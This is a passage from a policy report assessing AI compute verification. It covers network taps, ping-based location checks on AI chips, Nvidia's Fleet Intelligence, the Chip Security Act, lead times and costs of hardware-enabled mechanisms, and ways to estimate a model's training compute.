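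There is much less evidence here than for recomputation. Baker and colleagues wrote that many verification technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Their list of open problems includes designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures. It also includes network taps, which would copy the data passing between AI chips, although they say suitable products may already exist. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes adding such taps to existing data centers and recomputing the work on machines that each side trusts, and it gives design details that other researchers can challenge.

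A prototype tap that copies all the traffic between two chips would show that the recording works, but it would not show that the chips did only the declared work, which is what a regulator wants to know. Baker and colleagues list the analysis needed to show that as a separate open problem.

The nearest example of independent testing is the 2025 attacks on trusted execution environments, in which the researchers, rather than Intel or AMD, chose which weaknesses to look for. An enclosure has not been tested comparably if only its designers have tried to open it.

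### What a stronger demonstration would include

Before collecting results, researchers should publish a test plan that names the honest setups, the threshold for an alarm and the result that would count as failure. Otherwise, even researchers acting in good faith can leave out an inconvenient setup or choose a favorable threshold afterward.

An outside team should then attack the whole system with resources comparable to those of the adversary in the claim. For a claim about criminal groups, RAND's OC3 category would provide a concrete budget. The team should know the design, because a real attacker may learn it, and should be free to report what it breaks. Regulators can publish the outcome and the cost of a successful attack without revealing the method.

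Field trials are harder because operators who volunteer are usually cooperative. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programs based on voluntary commitments by companies, which could reveal problems with maintenance, false alarms and overhead. To test how well the system resists cheating, the organizers could secretly ask some operators to break the rules and reward those who avoided detection. If 20 operators cheated independently and inspectors caught all of them, the organizers could be 95% confident only that inspectors would detect more than about 86% of cheating of the kind those operators had attempted.

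## Assessing whether AI chips can be located

Nvidia says its location software covers more than 100,000 chips, far more than any prototype in the previous section. The software uses ping-based location verification, the method of timed messages that IAPS proposed. The calculation rests on well-understood physics, but whether a regulator could rely on the result also depends on the secrecy of the chip's signing key, the quality of its network connection and what happens when the chip doesn't answer.

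### How a ping limits a chip's distance

The method uses landmarks, which are secure servers in known places. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
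4. The landmark subtracts the time the chip needed to produce the signature and converts the rest into a maximum distance.

The formula is

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2.

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 km in a vacuum. If 10 milliseconds remain after subtracting the processing time, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away at fiber speed, or 1,500 km at vacuum speed. Subtracting a millisecond too much makes the fiber limit 100 km too small, so a cautious landmark operator subtracts only the shortest time in which the chip could have signed.

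An owner can delay the chip's reply, but this only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. A chip in Shanghai could appear to be anywhere within 5,000 km of a landmark in Osaka, but that circle still contains Shanghai. The owner would need a faster signal to make the chip seem closer than it is, and no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. IAPS therefore suggests a firm time limit, after which the regulator would treat the chip's location as unconfirmed, whatever caused the delay.

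This reasoning depends on the signing key staying in the chip, because the response time is used to estimate the distance to whichever device signs the reply. If someone has extracted the key, a computer in Tokyo could answer for a chip in Shanghai and pass the check.

### An honest chip that fails

IAPS illustrates the method with two chips registered in Japan, one in Tokyo and one secretly resold to a buyer in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. The table includes the paper's own figures and adds the limits at the speed of light in a vacuum.

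| Chip's true location | One-way time to Osaka | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

At fiber speed, the method works as intended, ruling out China for the Tokyo chip but not for the Shanghai chip. (North Korea lies partly inside the smaller circle, but IAPS considers it an implausible location because it has so few internet connections.) At vacuum speed, the method can't rule out China for the Tokyo chip either, because Shanghai is only about 1,370 km from Osaka.

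Which signal speed to assume depends on the adversary. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and an owner can avoid much of this by renting a private fiber line. IAPS estimates that such a line between the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and the Polish city of Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. The signal would still travel no faster than light in fiber, so a limit based on that speed would still hold. Beating that limit would take a link through air or space, which IAPS thinks would require much more effort and might not work. A regulator worried about states might use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, but IAPS expects that this would often fail to confirm chips that are where their owners say they are, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases".

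Poor connections can make a location check useless, whichever speed is assumed. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times farther apart. At fiber speed, a 356-millisecond round trip shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

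More landmarks would help, since one in Tokyo would narrow the honest chip's possible location to a much smaller circle. The landmarks would also have to be secure. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of them shifted an estimated location by about 700 km.

Regulators also need to decide how precise the check must be. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory verification, describes the task as checking that a chip stays within a 50-mile radius. At fiber speed, this requires a net round trip of no more than about 0.8 milliseconds to a landmark at the center of the circle, so every data center would need a landmark nearby. Showing that a chip in Canada is not in China is much easier, and a few landmarks could do this for most of North America.

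### What $1 million pays for

IAPS estimates that the easier task would take at most several dozen landmarks worldwide, and bases its estimate of under $1 million on that number. It estimates that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 initially and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to host and maintain, but calls these figures "extremely tentative". At those rates, 40 servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years and up to $1.42 million over five. The estimate of under $1 million is therefore plausible for a short program but could be too low for a longer one.

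These figures cover only the landmarks. According to IAPS, the system also needs a secret key in each chip, secure storage for the keys, software to answer the challenges and a more detailed cryptographic design. The security modules in existing chips could probably perform these functions after a firmware update, but engineers still have to write, test and maintain that update. A registry of where each chip belongs and the staff to run it would cost extra.

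Investigating unconfirmed chips could cost more than the landmarks. Chips in the same building share a network route, so a poor connection would usually leave the whole site unconfirmed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator checks 1,000 data centers, cannot confirm half of them, and spends $5,000 investigating each unconfirmed site. One round of investigations would cost $2.5 million, so the regulator might save money by spending more on landmarks.

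### Why pinging still needs inspections

Once the landmarks exist, checking another chip costs almost nothing, whereas inspectors have to travel to every site they examine. This helps explain why Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen found pinging more cost-effective than physical inspections in a cost-benefit analysis published in September 2026 by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They identified these as the two best ways to verify a chip's location and concluded that the most effective approach would probably combine pinging with a small number of inspections.

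The value of a few inspections depends on how inspectors choose what to examine. If they check n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one diverted chip is

1 − (1 − share diverted)^n.

If 1% of chips have been diverted, 300 checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of detecting at least one missing chip, as in the earlier example of altered chips. If only 0.1% have been diverted, 300 checks have a 26% chance, and inspectors would need almost 3,000 to reach 95%.

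The formula assumes that inspectors draw every chip independently from the whole stock, which is expensive when the chips are spread over many buildings. If one of 100 equally sized data centers has secretly sent all its chips to China, 1% of the total is again missing. But inspectors would have to visit about 95 of the 100 sites to check 300 randomly chosen chips. If they can afford only ten visits, their chance of choosing the empty building is 10%, however many chips they count at each site.

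If the chips that were supposed to be in the empty building stopped answering pings, or answered too slowly, inspectors could go there first. If the owner had extracted the chips' keys and the site still seemed normal, random visits would be the only way to discover that the chips were gone. Ten random visits every three months would give inspectors about a 34% chance of finding the empty site within a year. That might deter a company with much to lose, but it would not reliably catch a state.

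The main US agency that carries out on-site inspections is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls these inspections effective but labor-intensive and notes that BIS has limited resources for the volume of goods it controls. Accredited private auditors could help, but no system exists to accredit them. The same gap limits outside evaluation of AI models.

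### Chips that cannot or do not answer

A chip in a warehouse or shipping container has no power and cannot reply to a location check. Smugglers can therefore divert it before its first check, and the regulator will know only that the chip has not replied months after its sale. An honest buyer's chip might not reply either, because the data center is unfinished or the chip is being kept as a spare. Chips in use also go silent during repairs and network failures. A long silence is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone has broken the law.

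Some sites are offline on purpose. The SL5 draft would have companies keep their most valuable weights on isolated networks, so a company that followed it could not let the chips on those networks answer messages from the internet. The company would need a tightly controlled exception or regular inspections. A regulator that treated every unresponsive chip as suspect would penalize some of the most secure data centers.

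Extracted keys, like those taken from server processors in the TEE.fail attack, are harder to deal with because the chip seems to answer normally. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by measurable physical differences instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A regulator would need to know how often the method would confuse two chips among 100,000, and whether an owner could imitate or alter a fingerprint.

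Even an accurate location does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia without importing anything, and every chip there will pass a location check. Separate Commerce Department rules on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Enforcing them requires cloud companies to know their customers.

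Location data is also of little use for monitoring chips that are in China legally. The United States has licensed some sales there on condition that the buyers identify later users and prevent unauthorized remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that buyers can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide who benefits. Locating a chip to within a circle hundreds of kilometers wide cannot show whether it is at an approved company in Shanghai or a banned one nearby.

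### From demonstrations to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Developers had demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 by September 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In December, Nvidia announced the product now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data about the chips' health, use and location to a service run by Nvidia. The program was optional, and Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it could not switch a chip off.

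Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026. Its strongest feature is attestation, which can check that a chip is genuine and correctly configured. TecnoAndroid reports that attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, although the rest of the service supports them. Attestation is therefore unavailable on the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, both models featured in a $160 million smuggling case that US authorities announced in late 2025.

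In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud companies in the region to enroll if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Participation remained voluntary for others, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

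On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialize in AI to use Fleet Intelligence to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The plan resembles CSET's recommendation, except that the manufacturer would do some of the inspecting. Nvidia gave no start date and did not specify how the audits would verify location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

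The figure of 100,000 chips, from the same announcement, is good evidence that the software can run at scale in working data centers. But most of these customers presumably had no reason to hide their chips. The figure does not show how many diverted chips the software has found, how often it reports the wrong location for honest operators' chips, or whether it would detect an operator that tampered with its reports. Because customers install the program on their own servers, the most important thing to test is how well it works against dishonest operators.

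US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected diversion of chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had studied the company's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips. If the count was accurate, it shows only where the chips were when Nvidia checked. It would take repeated checks to show that they stayed there and customer records to show who used them.

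### China's objection

In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, contained backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to get in). Nvidia denied it, and its chief security officer wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* links the regulator's questions to American proposals for tracking chips.

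A ping reveals a chip's identity and its maximum distance from the landmark, but doesn't allow anyone to read the owner's data or stop the chip, so it needs much less access than the word "backdoor" suggests. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including how heavily customers use their chips, though Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can inspect it. A foreign government might still object to an American company holding a list of the country's data centers, and might suspect that a later update could add an off-switch. Technical limits on what the software can do would address only part of this objection.

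### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location verification compulsory. It would require advanced AI chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the location requirement.

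Whether 180 days is enough depends on what the department accepts as verification. The bill does not prescribe a technology. Companies could use pings, on-site inspections or sworn statements about where their chips are, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A company could produce a sworn statement within days, but a smuggler could lie in one. Pinging new chips within 180 days seems achievable for Nvidia, which already sells chips that support the software, although other manufacturers might need longer. A system that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips would be far harder to build, and nothing Nvidia has announced shows that one could be ready in that time.

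The industry's trade association called the requirements potentially unfeasible in March 2026, but Nvidia representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet them.

The bill leaves the location data with companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of a problem. This reduces the risk of government surveillance, but it relies on manufacturers to investigate their own customers. If Nvidia does not receive a customer's location data, it may never have evidence to report. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring companies to collect the data and auditing a sample of their records.

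The requirement also applies only at export. Chips already abroad would be covered only if their owners installed an update, and the bill would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong country. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House version, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a license before going online. That would enforce the rules as well as check location, but it would also bring the political problems of disabling chips remotely.

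The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final version. People familiar with the talks said the text had changed little and could appear within days (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). As of 4 December, Congress had neither released nor passed the final defense bill, though it has passed one every year for the last half century. If the president signed it on 31 December and the original deadline had not changed, the Commerce Department would have until 29 June 2027.

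## Estimating lead times and costs for hardware changes

The lead time for a hardware change runs from the decision to proceed until the change covers enough chips or sites to make a difference. Published estimates for hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) range from under a year to about eight years, but they refer to different mechanisms, and some use an earlier endpoint than others. The 180-day deadline in the Chip Security Act would be far too short for a mechanism that needs new circuits, because a manufacturer would have to design, test and produce them and then sell enough of the new chips.

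### Four mechanisms and what they add

On-chip metering could build on the counters already in chips like the H100. The cheapest approach, which Ansari takes from RAND, adds logic that enforces a maximum set by a license. Engineers would still have to stop the owner from altering the count.

Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down when its license runs out. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would build the check into the chip as thousands of small security blocks. Each block works roughly as follows:

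1. The block generates a random number.
2. The license issuer returns a signed license tied to that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory has permanently written into the chip.
4. A valid license gives the chip a usage allowance, which shrinks as the chip computes.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off logic that the chip needs.

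A license for 2.6 × 10^21 operations would last 30 days on a chip running constantly at 10^15 operations per second, or 60 days at half that speed. In December 2024, CNAS stressed that such a license does not imply a remote off-switch that someone could use at will. The issuer can refuse the next license, but the chip works until the current one runs out. Shorter licenses would stop a smuggled chip sooner but give honest owners more renewals to manage.

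With many blocks, an attacker cannot free the chip by defeating just one. However, Ansari points out that the blocks are spread across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

Limits on chip-to-chip links would let a buyer use powerful chips but not combine enough of them to train a frontier model. CNAS describes a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which the exporter can update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of a model's answers, but not the gradients, which are the corrections that chips exchange during training.

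Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes 2 bytes. One full exchange would then be 200 GB and take almost three hours at 20 MB per second, the speed that served 100,000 users in the earlier example. But if developers found a way to train with 1% as much data per exchange, each exchange would take 100 seconds. Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training, which spreads a run across distant sites, among the main difficulties for verification. A link limit that works when engineers design it may therefore be too loose by the time most chips have it.

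The flexHEG design needs the most new parts. Scher and Thiergart list six: a secure processor, an enclosure that detects tampering, a way to disable the chip, control over the AI chip's operation, an update process, and confidential communication between devices. The secure processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can inspect all the data and instructions that pass between them. Because the devices can authenticate one another's messages, they could add up the computation of a whole cluster and report only that the total was below a limit.

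Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper detector separate from this processor so that nobody could trigger the detector remotely. That partly answers the worry about foreign off-switches. Ansari also points out that the processor is a single point of failure and that the published literature has not addressed how much it would slow the AI chip.

### Firmware, add-on hardware and new chips

The same function can have very different lead times depending on where engineers put it. They could add a license check through a firmware update, a processor fitted next to an existing chip, or a circuit in the next generation of chips.

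| Stage | Firmware update | Add-on to existing servers | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Decide who issues licenses and what happens without one | Also fit each server model | Also decide which functions to make permanent |
| Design | Software | Secure processor and enclosure | Circuits within the AI chip |
| Security review | Attack the software | Also try to open the enclosure | Also look for flaws added in the factory |
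| Fabrication | None | A simpler processor, plus enclosures | A full generation of AI chips |
| Certification | Test each firmware version | Test the assembled device | Test the finished chip |
| Deployment | Owners install it | Technicians visit each site | Buyers gradually replace or outnumber old chips |

These stages can overlap, but a project may have to return to design after the security review. A firmware team can then correct the code, whereas a chip team may have to pay for another fabrication run and wait for it.

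Reviewing new chips is especially hard when the parties do not trust one another. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to check that a factory has made a chip as designed. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of defense. A domestic regulator that trusts its country's chip makers might skip some of these layers, but a treaty partner probably could not.

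For certification, CNAS points to FIPS 140-3, an existing four-level US standard for secure processors. CNAS recommends that the standards agency NIST and industry identify what such standards lack for HEMs. Until they do, a manufacturer cannot know exactly which requirements its chip must meet.

### What the published estimates count

The shortest estimate is for firmware changes. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie proposes a minimal form of offline licensing that existing chips could support within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. According to CNAS, Nvidia's recent data center chips already verify their firmware and prevent owners from reinstalling older versions. Because these chips remain vulnerable to physical attack, the one-year estimate applies to a weak version of offline licensing.

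The other estimates concern stronger hardware.

| Estimate | Development | Production and spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie, firmware licensing | Within a year | Depends on owners installing it | Not given |
| CNAS, hardened security on AI chips | 18 months to 4 years | 4 years, as Ansari reports | 5.5 to 8 years |
| Scher and Thiergart, add-on flexHEG | 1 to 2 years | 1 year | 2 to 3 years |
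| Scher and Thiergart, new secure chips | At least 2 years | More than 1 year | More than 3 years |

CNAS bases its development estimate mainly on the fact that chips already have many of the necessary functions. Firms would therefore not start from nothing, but this is little evidence of how long it will take to make those functions resist tampering. If firms began in January 2027, coverage would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, according to CNAS's figures.

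Scher and Thiergart expect the add-on version to take less time because its processor can be simpler than an AI chip and technicians can fit it to chips that already exist. Elsewhere, they give a wider range of two to five years for designing and implementing the main flexHEG design, whether inspectors fit it to existing chips or manufacturers add it before delivery. They describe their estimates as quick and preliminary and have "low confidence" in most of them.

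They also assume global political will comparable to America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This helps explain why their estimates are shorter than CNAS's, even though they ask readers to imagine the most capable states as adversaries. A regulator without emergency powers and funding should not plan on two to three years.

Petrie and colleagues write that the key flexHEG components could be developed "in the coming years". How many years depends on the security requirement. For the original concept, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. The early versions described in the 2025 report may compromise on security, so they could arrive sooner than a device that met this stricter standard.

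One real project for comparison is OpenTitan, an open-source design for a small security chip that checks whether a machine's firmware is genuine. Petrie and colleagues recommend it as one possible basis for the flexHEG processor. Google announced the project in November 2019. The first validated chips were ready in February 2024, more than four years later, and production began about a year after that.

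A flexHEG team could reuse the work done on OpenTitan, so it might not need another five years. But OpenTitan was not designed to handle all the traffic of an AI chip, and it does not include a tamper-proof enclosure. To develop the whole add-on device in one to two years, the team would have to work much faster than OpenTitan's developers did on one simpler part.

### How fast new chips replace old ones

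Once every new chip carries a mechanism, its coverage depends on how fast the world's stock of computing power grows. Suppose the stock is S at the start, none of it covered, and grows by a factor g each year. After t years the total is S × g^t. If nobody retires any chips, the uncovered part is still S, so the covered share is

1 − S ÷ (S × g^t) = 1 − g^(−t).

The table shows the result for two assumed growth rates. If computing power grows by a factor of 2.3 per year, it doubles about every 10 months. If it grows by a factor of 1.3, it doubles about every 32 months.

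| Years after the switch | Covered share, g = 1.3 | Covered share, g = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 57% |
| 2 | 41% | 81% |
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 65% | 96% |

This explains much of the gap between the estimates of how long new chips take to spread. Scher and Thiergart ask when new chips will make up a large fraction of computing power, which takes little more than a year at the faster growth rate. An estimate of four years makes sense if growth is slow or if "sufficiently widespread" means nearly all computing power.

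Recent spending suggests that growth is closer to the faster rate, although spending does not measure installed computing power. CNAS (2026) reports that five large American technology companies plan almost $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, mostly for AI infrastructure. It also finds that chip manufacturing is becoming a binding constraint, which could slow growth.

Retiring old chips would raise the covered share. If owners scrapped 10% of the old chips each year, coverage after four years at the slower rate would be 77% instead of 65%. But owners have good reason to keep old chips running during a shortage.

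A mechanism can also cover a high share of computing power while leaving many chips uncovered. In an invented example, the world has 10 million AI chips when the switch happens, and each new chip is three times as powerful as an old one. After two years at the faster rate, the mechanism covers 81% of computing power but only 59% of chips. All 10 million old chips remain uncovered, enough for 100 clusters of 100,000. That might not matter to a regulator who wants to monitor most commercial use, but it would matter a great deal under a treaty that one secret training run could defeat.

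The uncovered stock also grows while engineers develop the mechanism. If development takes three years and computing power grows by 2.3 times a year, there will be about 12 times as much uncovered computing power at the switch as at the start. The formula does not capture this growth, because it gives 81% two years after the switch regardless of when the switch happens. Chips also do not necessarily become harmless as they age, because, as CNAS notes, better algorithms reduce the hardware needed to develop a model with a given dangerous capability.

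Governments could try to fit add-on devices to existing chips, but they would have to find the chips first. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips are easier to reach because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones.

Another option is to build the hardware into new chips before anyone has agreed how to use it. CNAS argues that governments could require the security features now and switch on particular controls later. This would limit the number of chips without the features, but buyers would have to accept a capability without knowing the rules it would enforce.

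Regulators can stagger compliance deadlines. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends this because companies can introduce location checks quickly but may need years of research to make other mechanisms secure. CNAS's version starts with early firmware licenses, then moves to chips that show evidence of tampering, and finally to chips that resist it. The first stage would be useful mainly as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of smuggling.

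### What the changes would cost

A chip maker's largest costs could come from slower chips and lost sales, but published work gives clearer figures for silicon than for these costs.

Scher and Thiergart rate flexHEG's feasibility as "medium", which means that fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary innovations in a year. At an assumed $500,000 per expert, that would cost under $100 million. This rough estimate covers design but not implementation, which they say could take thousands of people for many mechanisms.

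The chip area for embedded licensing looks small. Ansari calculates that 10,000 security blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5% of its transistors.

Even if protection against physical attack tripled the size of each block, the blocks would take up only 1.5% of the chip's area in total, so area is unlikely to be the main objection to this design.

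A loss of speed could cost much more. If the flexHEG processor slowed an AI chip by 5%, the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster would need about 5,260 more chips to do the same work. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, those would cost $158 million, more than the design budget above. The 5% is also an assumption, because nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown. A regulator would learn more about the likely cost from measuring it on a prototype than from another estimate of chip area.

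Operating costs include issuing licenses, protecting the signing keys and replacing devices that disable themselves by mistake. If a fault at the license issuer stopped the same cluster for a day, and computing time was worth $2 per chip-hour, the owner would also lose $4.8 million. Longer licenses would reduce this risk. The workshop report *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats cost, operational impact and lead time as questions for further research.

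| Cost | What published work provides |
|---|---|
| Design | Scher and Thiergart's bound on expert effort; CNAS's estimate in years |
| Chip area | Ansari's estimate of under 1% for embedded blocks |
| Performance loss | An open question, according to Ansari |
| Certification | An existing standard that CNAS wants adapted, without a price |
| Operation | A subject for research, according to the workshop report |
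| Lost sales | An argument from CNAS that sales could rise |

CNAS expects HEMs to help American chip makers because export controls already cost them a lot of revenue. The promise of access to more markets could therefore persuade companies to fund the research themselves. This is plausible for countries that would otherwise face a ban, but less so for buyers who can already get unrestricted chips, and for China, whose regulator is concerned about backdoors. A manufacturer that added licensing before its competitors could lose those customers, so the cost in sales depends partly on whether governments impose the requirement on all manufacturers at once.

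## Assessing whether training compute can be measured

Manufacturers are probably years away from selling chips with operation counters that the owner cannot falsify. Until then, anyone estimating a model's training compute has to rely on the developer's records, the cloud provider's records, or what is visible from outside the data center. The developer has the most precise figures but may have a reason to understate them. Satellite images can be taken without anyone's consent, but they don't show what the chips are computing.

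### The developer's records

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways. One, the rule of thumb applied earlier to GPT-2, starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are the model's weights. The forward pass, in which the model processes a token, takes about two operations per weight. The backward pass, which calculates how to correct the weights, takes about twice as many, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The formula suits standard dense models, which use every weight for every token. Developers of models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token should count only that fraction.

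The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. If 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s run at 40% utilization for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is six times the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A dense model with 500 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, gives the same total by the other formula.

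An auditor can check one method against the other. Suppose the developer reported the same chips and the same 90 days, but a token count that implied only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilization would be about 13%, which could mean that the chips broke down often or that they trained something else. This comparison would not expose a developer who falsified both sets of records consistently.

The hardware method also requires the right peak speed. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. According to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's data sheets normally double both figures by assuming sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic but does not apply to most uses. An auditor who chose the wrong figure could overstate the total fourfold.

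### Which computation to count

The larger disagreement is about which compute to count in the total. The table uses invented figures for a model whose final training run falls below the European threshold.

| Activity | FLOP | Running total | Why people dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 | Undisputed |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Much of it goes into generating practice answers, some of which the model never learns from |
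| Synthetic data | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | A different model generated the data |
| Discarded runs | 4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Their weights are not in the final model |
| Training a teacher model | 3 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 | The teacher may also be a separate product |

The last row concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Depending on the rule, the same model is either 30% below the threshold or 4.5 times above it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives a real example. DeepSeek produced its V3 model partly by distilling R1, but V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training R1.

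The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the thresholds in the AI Act. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and make exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

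The Commission's AI Act guidelines include a hardware-based and an architecture-based method for estimating training compute. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of expecting it to, and must state their estimate and how they made it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. They therefore need a forecast before training ends as well as a final total.

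The Commission's rules partly close the distillation loophole. Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that the compute used for a distilled or compressed model includes the compute used for the original. The rule for modifying someone else's model is looser. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore use almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train without taking on those duties, although a new model trained with that much compute would be well above the threshold for systemic risk.

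Casper and colleagues propose counting all the computation that led to the final system, including discarded work. They criticize earlier guidance from the industry's Frontier Model Forum and the Commission's draft for exclusions that would let developers leave out large parts of a project. They would exempt only openly available resources and work done solely to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to submit an itemized report that auditors could check. Regulators would update the thresholds regularly and set separate ones for compute and cost, because a developer can replace cheap machine-generated data with expensive human work that uses no computation.

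Because open resources are exempt, a developer that distilled another company's open model would not count the compute used to train that model. Casper and colleagues accept this because records of how others made open resources are often inconsistent, and because anyone can already use those resources. Their reasons are practical, but the exemption would make the developer's total a less reliable indicator of the new model's abilities.

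### What cloud companies can measure

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company holds a second set of records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, found that cloud companies already record which hardware each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter these records. Multiplying the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilization gives an estimate of the customer's compute budget. Assuming full utilization gives an upper limit on the compute of any training run the customer could have carried out with those chips.

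The estimate depends on its assumptions. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and roughly 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26. A regulator that used the higher chip count to decide which customers to examine could miss some that were able to perform 10^26 operations.

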